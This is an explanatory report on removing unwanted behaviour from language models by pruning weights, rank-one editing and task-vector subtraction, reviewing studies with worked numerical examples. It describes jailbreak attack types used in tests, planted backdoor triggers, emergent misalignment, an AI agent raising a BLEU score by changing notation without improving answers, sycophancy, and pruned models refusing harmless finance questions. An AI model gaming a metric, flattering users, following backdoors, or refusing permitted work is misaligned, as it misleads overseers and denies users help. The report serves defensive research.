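# Pruning, Model Editing and Adapter Merging as Ways to Remove Unwanted Behaviour from Trained Language Models

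## What pruning, editing and merging do to a model's weights

Pruning, model editing and adapter merging change what a trained language model does by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Model editing computes a small change to chosen weights so that the model gives a different output on a defined set of inputs. Adapter merging adds or subtracts a separately trained change to the weights. Engineers mostly prune models to make them smaller and merge adapters to give them new skills, but all three methods can also remove unwanted behaviour, such as helping to write malware or reciting a copyrighted book. Developers usually address such behaviour with further training.

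### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of the computation is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, a vector x, into another, y = Wx. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the weights given by one row of W.

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly built layers. Each token has a vector that passes up through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer adds to the stream in two steps, computing each addition from the stream's current value. First, the layer's attention heads,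 working independently of each other, copy information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the current one. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Each of its units, called neurons, computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, has 28 layers, a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token, 8,960 neurons in each layer and 1.54 billion weights, three quarters of them in the MLPs (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026, *Scalpel and Brush*). Each neuron accounts for 4,608 weights. Heads and neurons only add to the stream, so an engineer can delete one and leave the rest of the model in place, although every later layer then receives a slightly different sum.

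### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is continued training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so the update contains as many numbers as the model has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that for GPT-3 this means 175 billion numbers for each new task, and hypothesises that the useful part of the update is much simpler than its size suggests. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, therefore freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product BA has the same shape as W₀.

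The rank r of an adapter is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the change can act in. A rank-one matrix is one column vector times one row vector, so it responds to the input along a single direction and alters the output along a single direction. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. Using r = 4 on two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add the adapter to the model's weights, giving W = W₀ + BA, and can recover W₀ later by subtracting BA.

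### One form for all three interventions

Koltcov and colleagues write both pruning and editing as W′ = W + Δ, where W is the original weight matrix, Δ the change and W′ the new matrix. Merging fits the same form. For any input x, the matrix's output shifts by Δx, so the side effects of an intervention depend on how large Δx is for different inputs.

Pruning sets the weight change Δ to −W at the chosen entries and to zero everywhere else. The existing weights fix the size and sign of the change, so whoever prunes chooses only which entries to change. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this constraint by multiplying the chosen weights by 1 + α. Setting α to −1 makes the weights zero, which is pruning. Values between −1 and 0 only weaken them, and values below −1 reverse their sign.

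In model editing, the engineer computes Δ from an input and the output wanted for it. In the basic edit, Δ is a rank-one matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adds one to an MLP matrix in a middle layer so that, for example, the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. *Steer2Edit* (2026) instead makes many small rank-one changes to the output matrices of single attention heads and the output columns of single neurons, which add directly to the residual stream.

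In merging, the weight change Δ comes from training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and forms new weights θ + λτ, where θ is all the model's weights and λ is a scaling factor. A negative λ is meant to undo what the fine-tuning taught. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank task vector, and the person who merges it chooses only its sign and strength.

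Activation steering, a related technique, adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs and leaves W unchanged. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering, fine-tuning and LoRA with one formula, in which steering changes the constant term b in Wx + b. Unlike Δx, a fixed addition of this kind does not vary with the input x.

### A two-by-two example

Let W have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The input k = (1, 1) gives the output (2, 4), with row 2 producing 1·1 + 3·1 = 4. Suppose the 4 is the unwanted behaviour and the output should be (2, 0).

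Zeroing row 2 achieves this, while zeroing only one of its two weights would leave a 1 or a 3. But zeroing the row also changes the output for other inputs. For (1, −1), the output changes from (2, −2) to (2, 0).

A rank-one edit changes the output for each input in proportion to that input's overlap with k. The output for k needs to change by (0, −4), and the overlap of k with itself is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, so the edit Δ is the column (0, −2) times the row (1, 1), which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−2, −2). After the edit, the output for k is (2, 0). The input (1, −1) keeps its old output because its overlap with k is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.

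Suppose instead that fine-tuning caused the fault in W by adding a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2). Subtracting that matrix makes the same repair. Subtracting half of it gives the output (2, 2) for k, so half of the fault remains.

| Intervention | Rows of W′ | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0), (1, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, −2) | (2, 1) |
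| Pruning row 2 | (2, 0), (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Rank-one edit, or subtracting the whole fine-tuning change | (2, 0), (−1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Subtracting half of the fine-tuning change | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |

The last column shows that the edit also changes the output for (1, 0), which partly overlaps with k, and changes it more than pruning does. The example therefore doesn't establish that editing is the better method. Whether the change is damage depends on how the fault arose. If W was sound apart from its output for k, the edit has spoiled the output for (1, 0). If fine-tuning caused the fault, the model gave (2, −1) for this input before fine-tuning, and subtraction has restored that output. Real fine-tuning usually also teaches the model something worth keeping, and subtraction removes that too.

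### Kinds of unwanted behaviour

Some unwanted behaviours appear on a wider range of inputs than others. Memorised knowledge and single false or outdated facts appear on a narrow range. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" to mean specific training data that a model's weights encode, and they extracted whole books, nearly word for word, from a commercial model.

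Harmful compliance means giving a usable answer to any request that the model should refuse. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but a jailbreak (a prompt or other manipulation that gets round the refusal) can still bring out the answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the ability to produce such answers as a separate target from the tendency to refuse. They find that a model can lose much of that ability and still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks.

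Toxic style has more to do with how a model replies than with the subject of the reply. Ilharco and colleagues targeted insulting text from GPT-2, an early language model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues targeted sexist answers, which five models gave in 57.9% of cases on average when instructed to. Giving sexist answers on instruction is also harmful compliance, so the categories overlap.

A backdoor is behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. In the classic case, an adversary plants the trigger during training, and the model behaves normally without it (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*). The researchers built a harmless imitation by training models to follow a planted hint that names the wrong answer to an exam question. After this training, adding the hint made one 20-billion-parameter model switch to the wrong answer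 on 70.3% of the questions it answered correctly without the hint, compared with 26.1% before the training.

General dispositions have no such trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned another model only on insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful replies to unrelated prompts, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who felt bored. This is called emergent misalignment, broadly bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow subject. A developer who knows a trigger can write examples that pair it with the right reply, and compare them with examples that lack it. A disposition offers no equally obvious examples to compare, so the target is harder to specify for both training and weight interventions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three weight edits after training all left the disposition in place.

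### Reasons to prefer a weight intervention to more training

The common argument for these interventions is that they cost less than retraining. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) observes that regulations change, facts go out of date and copyrighted material turns up in the training data. A developer cannot retrain a large model each time. An intervention may also need very little data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built edits against instructed lying from as few as 25 questions, each paired with an instruction to answer falsely and one to answer truthfully. They only had to run the model on these prompts and record its internal activity, without labelled replies or gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust weights. A change in the weights also stays in force when somebody deletes the system prompt, the standing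 instructions that an operator gives a model. On a benchmark of orders to deceive, the edits against lying raised the average share of honest replies across five models to 84.9%, compared with 63.0% for the unedited models and 77.4% for a system prompt demanding honesty. The researchers left fine-tuning out of the comparison because they considered its costs not comparable, so it remains unclear whether training would have done better.

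Ilharco and colleagues compared fine-tuning with task vector subtraction as ways to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Large. The original model produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered this to 1.8%. Subtracting a toxic task vector lowered it to 0.8% and harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly less than fine-tuning did. But the model is small and old by present standards, and the task vector came from fine-tuning on toxic comments, so merging still relies on training.

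Ordinary training can also be effective at first. In the hint-following model of He and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers cut the rate of switching from 70.3% to 5.9%. They argue that such repairs are often shallow and that further training easily undoes them. Weight interventions also need to be tested against further training.

Pruning can also be used to study how a model works. Orgad and colleagues use it mainly for this purpose, and they compare it to the study of brain lesions. If removing certain weights stops one behaviour but leaves others intact, that behaviour depended on those weights.

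### Localization signals

Before pruning or editing a model, an engineer has to decide which parts of it to change. A localization signal is a score for each weight, neuron, layer or direction that estimates how much a behaviour depends on it. Orgad and colleagues score individual weights by estimating how much less likely a harmful reply would become if that weight were set to zero. Meng and colleagues score layers and token positions. They corrupt the subject of a factual sentence, restore one internal state from an uncorrupted run, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

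Such scores can disagree. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second* (2024) compares four methods of locating memorised examples in text classifiers, finds that their results do not always align, and advises against relying too heavily on any one of them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried two scoring rules on instructed lying, and at most 4% of the weights chosen by either rule were chosen by both. Yet edits based on either rule raised the average rate of honest replies on the deception benchmark. An intervention can therefore work on weights other than those that a particular rule scores highly. The high-scoring weights are also not a self-contained mechanism, since the model collapsed when Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and zeroed all the others.

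### Four measurements of any attempt

**Reduction of the target** is the fall in the unwanted behaviour, and measuring it requires a score that tracks that behaviour. Orgad and colleagues use a score that stays low when a model agrees to a harmful request but supplies nothing usable. Koltcov and colleagues show how a score can mislead. They had an AI agent edit the small mathematics model to raise its BLEU score, which measures textual overlap with reference answers. On one class of equations, the edits raised the score by 24 to 32% on test problems by changing the notation, but the solutions became no more correct.

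Testing **generalization to new prompts** requires prompts that were not used to find or tune the intervention. In the two-by-two example, the input (1.1, 0.9) is similar but not identical to k, and the edit moves its output from (2.2, 3.8) to (2.2, −0.2), which is close to the desired output. For edited facts, Kolbeinsson and colleagues test ten rephrasings of each question. Orgad and colleagues use a harder test. They use one category of harm, such as malware, to find the weights, then measure the effect on another, such as privacy violations, after excluding prompts that belong to both.

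**Collateral damage** is the loss of abilities or behaviour that the intervention was meant to leave alone. Ilharco and colleagues report an extreme case using gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. Toxic output fell to 0.0%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, making the model useless. Researchers commonly check for collateral damage by testing the model on unrelated facts and on a general exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across many subjects. These tests can miss damage to behaviour close to the target. For example, the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues kept most of their benchmark scores but refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

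**Comparison with a matched random control** means repeating the intervention, with the same size and form, at randomly chosen places. In the example, moving the rank-one change from row 2 to row 1 gives (−2, 4) for k, which leaves the unwanted 4 in place. The control is necessary because crude damage can also suppress a behaviour. For example, a model that can no longer write coherent text cannot give usable instructions for malware. For the toxic task vector, Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector of equal magnitude, and the share of toxic text stayed at 4.8%.

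A random control can also help show whether an effect depends on which weights are changed or on what is written into them. In one run, Koltcov and colleagues' agent rewrote 64 columns of MLP output matrices and raised BLEU on its development problems from 0.461 to 0.590. Changes of the same size to random columns in the same layers gave 0.463 to 0.468. Writing a random direction into the agent's chosen columns gave 0.457, so the choice of columns alone did not produce the gain.

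## Pruning: setting selected weights to zero

Since the 1980s, engineers have made neural networks smaller by pruning weights that the networks can do without. Pruning to remove an unwanted behaviour instead requires finding weights that matter to that behaviour and to little else.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) was an early use of pruning against backdoors. It removes neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, since a planted trigger can use them. It then retrains the network briefly on clean data, because an attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in neurons that the network needs. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) applied a related idea to language models. Their "selective pruning" removes neurons that matter more for a targeted ability than for general performance. Both methods remove whole neurons, while more recent work selects individual weights.

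### How behaviour-targeted pruning selects weights

Orgad and colleagues' method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), starts from examples of the unwanted behaviour. A safety-trained model refuses to produce these, so the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and recorded its answers to 412 harmful requests. They also took 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public training set, to represent what the model should keep.

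The next step estimates how each weight affects the recorded answers. For a given prompt and answer, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W increases. The score of a weight is the product of the two, averaged over all the examples:

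I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). If W is 0.4 and the gradient is −0.5, the score is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, and zeroing the weight raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.2. That multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the gradient were +0.5, the score would be +0.2, and zeroing the same weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The researchers therefore keep the sign of the score, whereas SNIP, the compression method they adapted it from, uses only the absolute value.

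The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from W = 0.4 to W = 0, which is rarely exactly true. But it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to score every weight. Zeroing billions of weights one by one and measuring each result would be impossible in practice.

B-TAP then scores the same weights on the ordinary instructions, using absolute values because a large change in either direction could disturb an ability worth keeping. It makes one list of the small fraction q of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, and a second list of the fraction p with the largest absolute scores on ordinary instructions. It zeroes only the weights that are on the first list but not on the second. The table applies this rule to four invented weights.

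| Weight | Value W | Gradient on harmful answers | Score on harmful answers | Absolute score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Prune |
| B | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.15 | Keep: ordinary answers depend on it |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.01 | Keep: zeroing it would make harmful answers more likely |
| D | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 | 0.00 | Keep: too little effect |

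Weight B has the strongest effect on harmful answers, and a method without the second list would prune it first. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest of the three main models, the first list held 0.004% of the weights and the second 0.07%. The researchers chose these cut-offs by testing different settings on another 100 harmful requests. Among the settings that almost eliminated harmful answers, they chose the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions.

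### The effect on harmful compliance

The other two main models were the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. If that range covers the Llama model, at least three quarters of the weights on its first list must have been spared because they were also on the second. Most of the weights that contributed strongly to harmful answers would then have been important for ordinary answers too.

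The researchers took the test requests from a separate collection and used eight kinds of attack to get past refusal. The attacks disguise, translate or lengthen the prompt, force the beginning of the reply, or alter the model itself. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 (refusal or nothing harmful) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

Pruning lowered the average score under every attack that worked on the original models, but by very different amounts. Against translated requests combined with instructions to ignore the rules, it cut the score by more than 99% in all three models. Against the longest prompts, filled with examples of compliance, it cut the score by over 90% in the Qwen models and 44% in Llama. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 against 0.218). Under an attack that disabled refusal and also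 wrote the start of the reply, the original Llama model scored 0.67 and the pruned one 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13 and the pruned 32-billion-parameter one 0.46, so the largest model still gave a good deal of harmful help to an attacker who could alter its weights.

A pruned model that can still refuse usually refuses harmful requests, even when an attacker has written the start of a harmful reply for it. With refusal disabled, it often repeats itself or writes nonsense, which means that pruning did more than strengthen refusal. Such output could also be a sign of general damage, but the pruned Llama and 14-billion-parameter models answered trivia questions about as coherently as before.

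Two controls test whether the choice of weights matters. For the matched random control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights in each matrix, with a similar distribution of sizes. Harmful answers and general ability both stayed at their original levels. This rules out the number of pruned weights as the explanation. The control is otherwise a weak test, because removing so few random weights from a large model has almost no effect on anything.

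In the second, more demanding control, the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and pruned those that came next in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, and the difference grew with the strength of the attack and the size of the model. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also did more harm to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but importance declines gradually along it, with no sharp boundary between "harmful weights" and the rest.

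When the researchers pruned only the weights they had identified from malware answers, the model also produced substantially less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions. Developers may therefore not need examples of every possible harm. The researchers did need at least 50 examples of a harm, because pruning based on fewer often damaged the model's general ability.

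B-TAP isolates some abilities better than others. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, with 1,000 trivia questions as the target, factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in proportion, and no setting removed one without the other. This makes the harmfulness finding more credible, because if B-TAP could isolate any ability, its success with harmfulness would reveal little about how a model is organised. The experiment targeted knowledge of trivia in general, so it does not show whether pruning could remove a single fact or subject.

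### Collateral damage near the target

The pruned models kept most of their general abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in the Llama model and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the standard benchmarks, instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models had become more cautious.

The damage was greater on questions close to the target behaviour. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised the Llama model's refusal rate on these harmless questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two pruned Qwen models still refused under 2% of the questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model began 73.0% of its replies with an apology and the 32-billion-parameter model 45.9%.

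The researchers also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm by asking them to say whether a request was harmful and explain why. At first the models mostly declined. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions, up from none before pruning. Most of the ability returned when the researchers supplied neutral opening words for the reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the Qwen model.

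The pruned models kept much of their understanding of harm, as the researchers conclude, but not all of it. With the opening words supplied, the pruned Llama model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model which understands harm but cannot produce it would suit content moderation. The pruned models would need further work first, since they refuse too often and the Llama model wrongly flags too many harmless requests.

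### Safety training makes the weights separable

Pruning worked much better on models that had been through safety training. Orgad and colleagues found that it could reduce the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by up to 92.2% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Under the same limit, it reduced the score of the version without instruction or safety training by only 47.5%.

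OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model, could be studied more closely because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. Pretraining on large amounts of text is followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful answers. The table shows the largest reduction in the harmfulness score that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points.

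| OLMo-3-7B after | Reduction when the model can still refuse | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| RL | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning seems to work very well until an attacker disables refusal, because most of its apparent success comes from making the model refuse more often. From DPO onwards, pruning also made the model less able to produce harmful answers. Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, were similar to those at the SFT stage, with a reduction of 39.7% once refusal was disabled.

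The researchers call this change "mechanistic compression". In their view, safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer weights, which are less involved in other abilities. The OLMo sequence supports this view but does not isolate the cause, because each stage adds more training of every kind as well as a new method. The researchers say that a controlled experiment is needed to determine whether DPO itself is responsible. The table also somewhat favours pruning, because its figures come from the best setting at each stage and the test prompts come from the same collection as the prompts the researchers used to find the weights.

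Model size also affects how well pruning works. In the Qwen2.5 family, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion it could, but with significant side effects, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the best results. If the trend continues, much larger commercial models might be easier to prune, but none of the work considered here shows this.

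### Retraining brings much of the behaviour back

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning had erased the knowledge behind harmful answers by fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers. This largely restored the models' ability to produce harmful answers. So few examples could not have taught the models the answers to all the test requests, so the knowledge must have survived the pruning, and the fine-tuning repaired the models' ability to use it.

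The recovery was incomplete. A second language model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median rating was 9 for unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. The pruned models received more low ratings, often because they copied the form of a harmful answer without its substance. For example, when asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, the unpruned model described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The automatic classifier scored these two answers similarly, at 0.95 and 0.81.

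The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions known to weaken refusal when used for fine-tuning. Afterwards, the pruned Llama model gave 88% fewer harmful answers than the unpruned one, but the pruned version of the largest Qwen model gave only 32% fewer. In this report's terms, pruning mostly suppressed harmful compliance rather than removing it.

### Pruning before misalignment training

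Orgad and colleagues also used pruning as a precaution against emergent misalignment. They used three sets of 6,000 examples, one each for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used these answers to score the original model's weights, pruned that model, and then gave it the same harmful fine-tuning.

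The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on as well as the unpruned ones did. For instance, those trained on bad medical advice gave it when asked medical questions, including the questions used to select the weights. But the bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. When a user told models trained on bad medical advice that she had had enough of her husband, the unpruned one suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, and the pruned one suggested couples therapy.

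This rules out the simplest explanation, that pruning just made the models worse at learning. Pruning weights found with one subject usually also reduced the spread after training on another. This is useful because a developer would seldom know in advance which bad examples somebody might use. Pruning random weights had no such effect, and pruning the weights for harmful compliance reduced the spread only occasionally and by much less. Complying with harmful requests and spontaneously giving harmful advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, even though both count as misalignment.

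The evidence comes from eight open-ended questions in two formats, with another language model judging the answers. The method had a drawback in at least one case, because the weights found with extreme-sports data in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were also important for writing code. Pruning came before the harmful training, so the results do not show that it can repair a model that is already misaligned. Weight edits that other researchers tried after such training left the disposition in place.

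### Pruning without gradients

Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of memory, so Si, Li and colleagues (2026) prune without them in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could learn the task on its own. They propose that models also contain "unsafe tickets", subnetworks left over from pretraining that produce harmful answers.

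Their score comes from Wanda, another compression method. Wanda multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the strength of the activations that reach it, which requires only running the model forwards. The researchers compute this score once while the model processes unsafe answers and once while it processes safe ones, then divide the unsafe score by the safe one. A weight with a high ratio is more strongly involved in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Unlike the signed score, the ratio cannot distinguish a weight that promotes an unsafe answer from one that suppresses it.

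The method makes up for this partly by searching. It removes 10% of the weights in one matrix at a time, recalculates the scores, and continues until 3% of the model's weights are gone. A more thorough version keeps several partly pruned models and compares their losses on safe and unsafe answers before pruning further. The search was essential, since the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10 when Si and colleagues instead pruned 3% evenly across the model in one pass.

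After pruning with the thorough search, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.17% of harmful requests, down from 22.8%. The success rates of four automated attacks fell from between 45.7% and 54.0% to between 0.67% and 21.8%. A quicker version of the search reached an unsafe rate of 1.67% in under eight minutes and needed 18 gigabytes of memory.

Pruning harmed the model's usefulness more than these figures show. The pruned model refused 46.0% of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious, up from 22.7% before pruning, and its score for ordinary answers fell to 7.13. The main alternative, a long safety prompt, eliminated unsafe answers and kept slightly more quality, at 7.33, but it raised refusals of these harmless requests to 59.7% and made every query slower. Pruning is therefore a different compromise and not clearly better in every respect.

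The safety scores also need to be read with caution. An answer counted as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it and it contained none of the phrases that the researchers took as signs of refusal, which included "illegal" and "unethical". An answer that gave full instructions and added that they were illegal would therefore have counted as safe. Some of the improvement could come from the model adding such warnings more often, which would not improve a score based on the classifier alone.

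Si and colleagues report neither a matched random control nor a test of retraining. They pruned 3% of the model's weights, which is 3,000 to 6,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues pruned. A random control would be much more informative at that scale, because removing 3% of a model's weights can clearly damage it. Without one, the results support pruning as a practical way to make a model refuse more, but they are weak evidence for an unsafe subnetwork. The researchers' own analysis supports this conclusion. After pruning, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, but the model's predictions for the text of unsafe prompts hardly changed.

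### Pruning against sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. They applied B-TAP to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and zeroed 1,000 weights in each, about one in ten million.

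To find the weights, they used 512 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until the user either proposed a wrong answer or, in half of the cases, only doubted the right one. They also included neutral factual questions and ordinary instructions as examples of behaviour to preserve. After pruning, the models yielded to the user less often, including on new questions, on a dataset not used in the selection, and under kinds of pressure absent from the examples, such as a user saying how much they want a certain answer to be true. Scores on general tasks stayed close to those of the original models.

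Shapira and colleagues also found that the pruned models were less likely to follow trustworthy sources, such as a textbook, an expert or the result of a lookup tool, even when the model had been wrong and the source was right. Pruning had made the models less likely to change their answers in general, whether or not they had a good reason to. The usual measurements would still count the pruning as a success.

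The researchers then repeated the selection with examples in which a reliable source, rather than the user, changed the model's answer. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before. Two selections for sycophancy that used different samples of examples shared 70–85% of their weights, while a selection for factual retrieval shared far fewer. Sycophancy and updating on reliable sources therefore depend partly on the same weights. The original method could not have protected the useful behaviour at any cut-off, because the examples to protect did not include it.

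Pruning may not be the cause of this connection, because unpruned commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion in 21% of cases when it came from the user and in 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions not to be sycophantic also lowered both rates. The side effect may therefore come from removing sycophancy itself, so other methods of removing it could have the same side effect.

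A protected set can only protect behaviours that someone thought to include. Orgad and colleagues discovered the refusals on personal finance in the same way, by testing a behaviour close to the target after pruning. Standard benchmarks would have revealed neither problem. Before pruning a model, developers need to identify which useful behaviours resemble the unwanted one and include examples of them in the protected set and, with different prompts, in the final test.

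### Does the behaviour live in the pruned weights?

When pruning a small set of weights stops a behaviour, the experiment shows that the behaviour, as tested, needs those weights. It does not show that the behaviour is located in them or that they are enough to produce it. If one weight passes information from the part of a model that recalls chemistry to the part that writes the answer, zeroing that weight can stop the answer while leaving the chemistry knowledge intact.

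Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for the behaviour, and their results fit that claim. A model that keeps only those weights collapses. Thirty examples were enough to restore much of the behaviour, which would be hard to explain if pruning had removed everything that produces it.

Their study also contains direct evidence against refusal having a single location. They compared two ways of choosing weights whose removal stops a model from refusing. One set was about 2,600 times larger than the other, and in Llama the overlap between them was only 0.02%, yet pruning either set had a similar effect on refusal. Suppressing refusal by pruning one set therefore does not prove that refusal is located there, since pruning an almost entirely different set also works.

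The critical weights for harmful answers are few, but they are spread widely across the model's layers. The researchers tried pruning only the selected weights within a limited range of layers. For refusal, five to seven neighbouring layers were enough to reproduce the full effect. For harmful answers, neither the lower nor the upper half of the layers was enough in any model, and another stretch of half the layers worked only in Llama.

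The pruned Llama model still scored 0.35 under the strongest attack, so at least some of its harmful answers did not require the removed weights. Whether a set of weights counts as necessary depends on the prompts and attacks in the test, and a new attack could produce harmful answers without those weights.

It is also unsafe to infer that a weight with a low score is unimportant. B-TAP scores each weight as if all the others stayed in place, then zeroes thousands together. Shapira and colleagues point out that adding up the separate scores ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights carry the same signal and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Zeroing one changes almost nothing, so both can have scores near zero, but zeroing both would stop the behaviour.

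## Model editing: rewriting selected weights

Unlike pruning, model editing lets an engineer specify what the model should produce in place of the unwanted output. Most editing research concerns facts, for which the replacement is easy to specify. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The main methods, known as locate-then-edit, first find the weights the model uses to recall the fact and then calculate a change to them.

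### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they record all the internal states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. In the last run, they add the noise again but restore one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value, then let the rest of the computation continue.

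Each run gives a probability for the correct answer, "Seattle". The total effect is the clean run's probability minus the corrupted run's. The indirect effect of a state is the probability with that state restored minus the corrupted run's. If the clean, corrupted and restored runs gave 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the total effect would be 0.5 and the indirect effect of the restored state would be 0.2.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, unsurprisingly, since the model is about to give its answer there. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' contributions had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6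 for attention.

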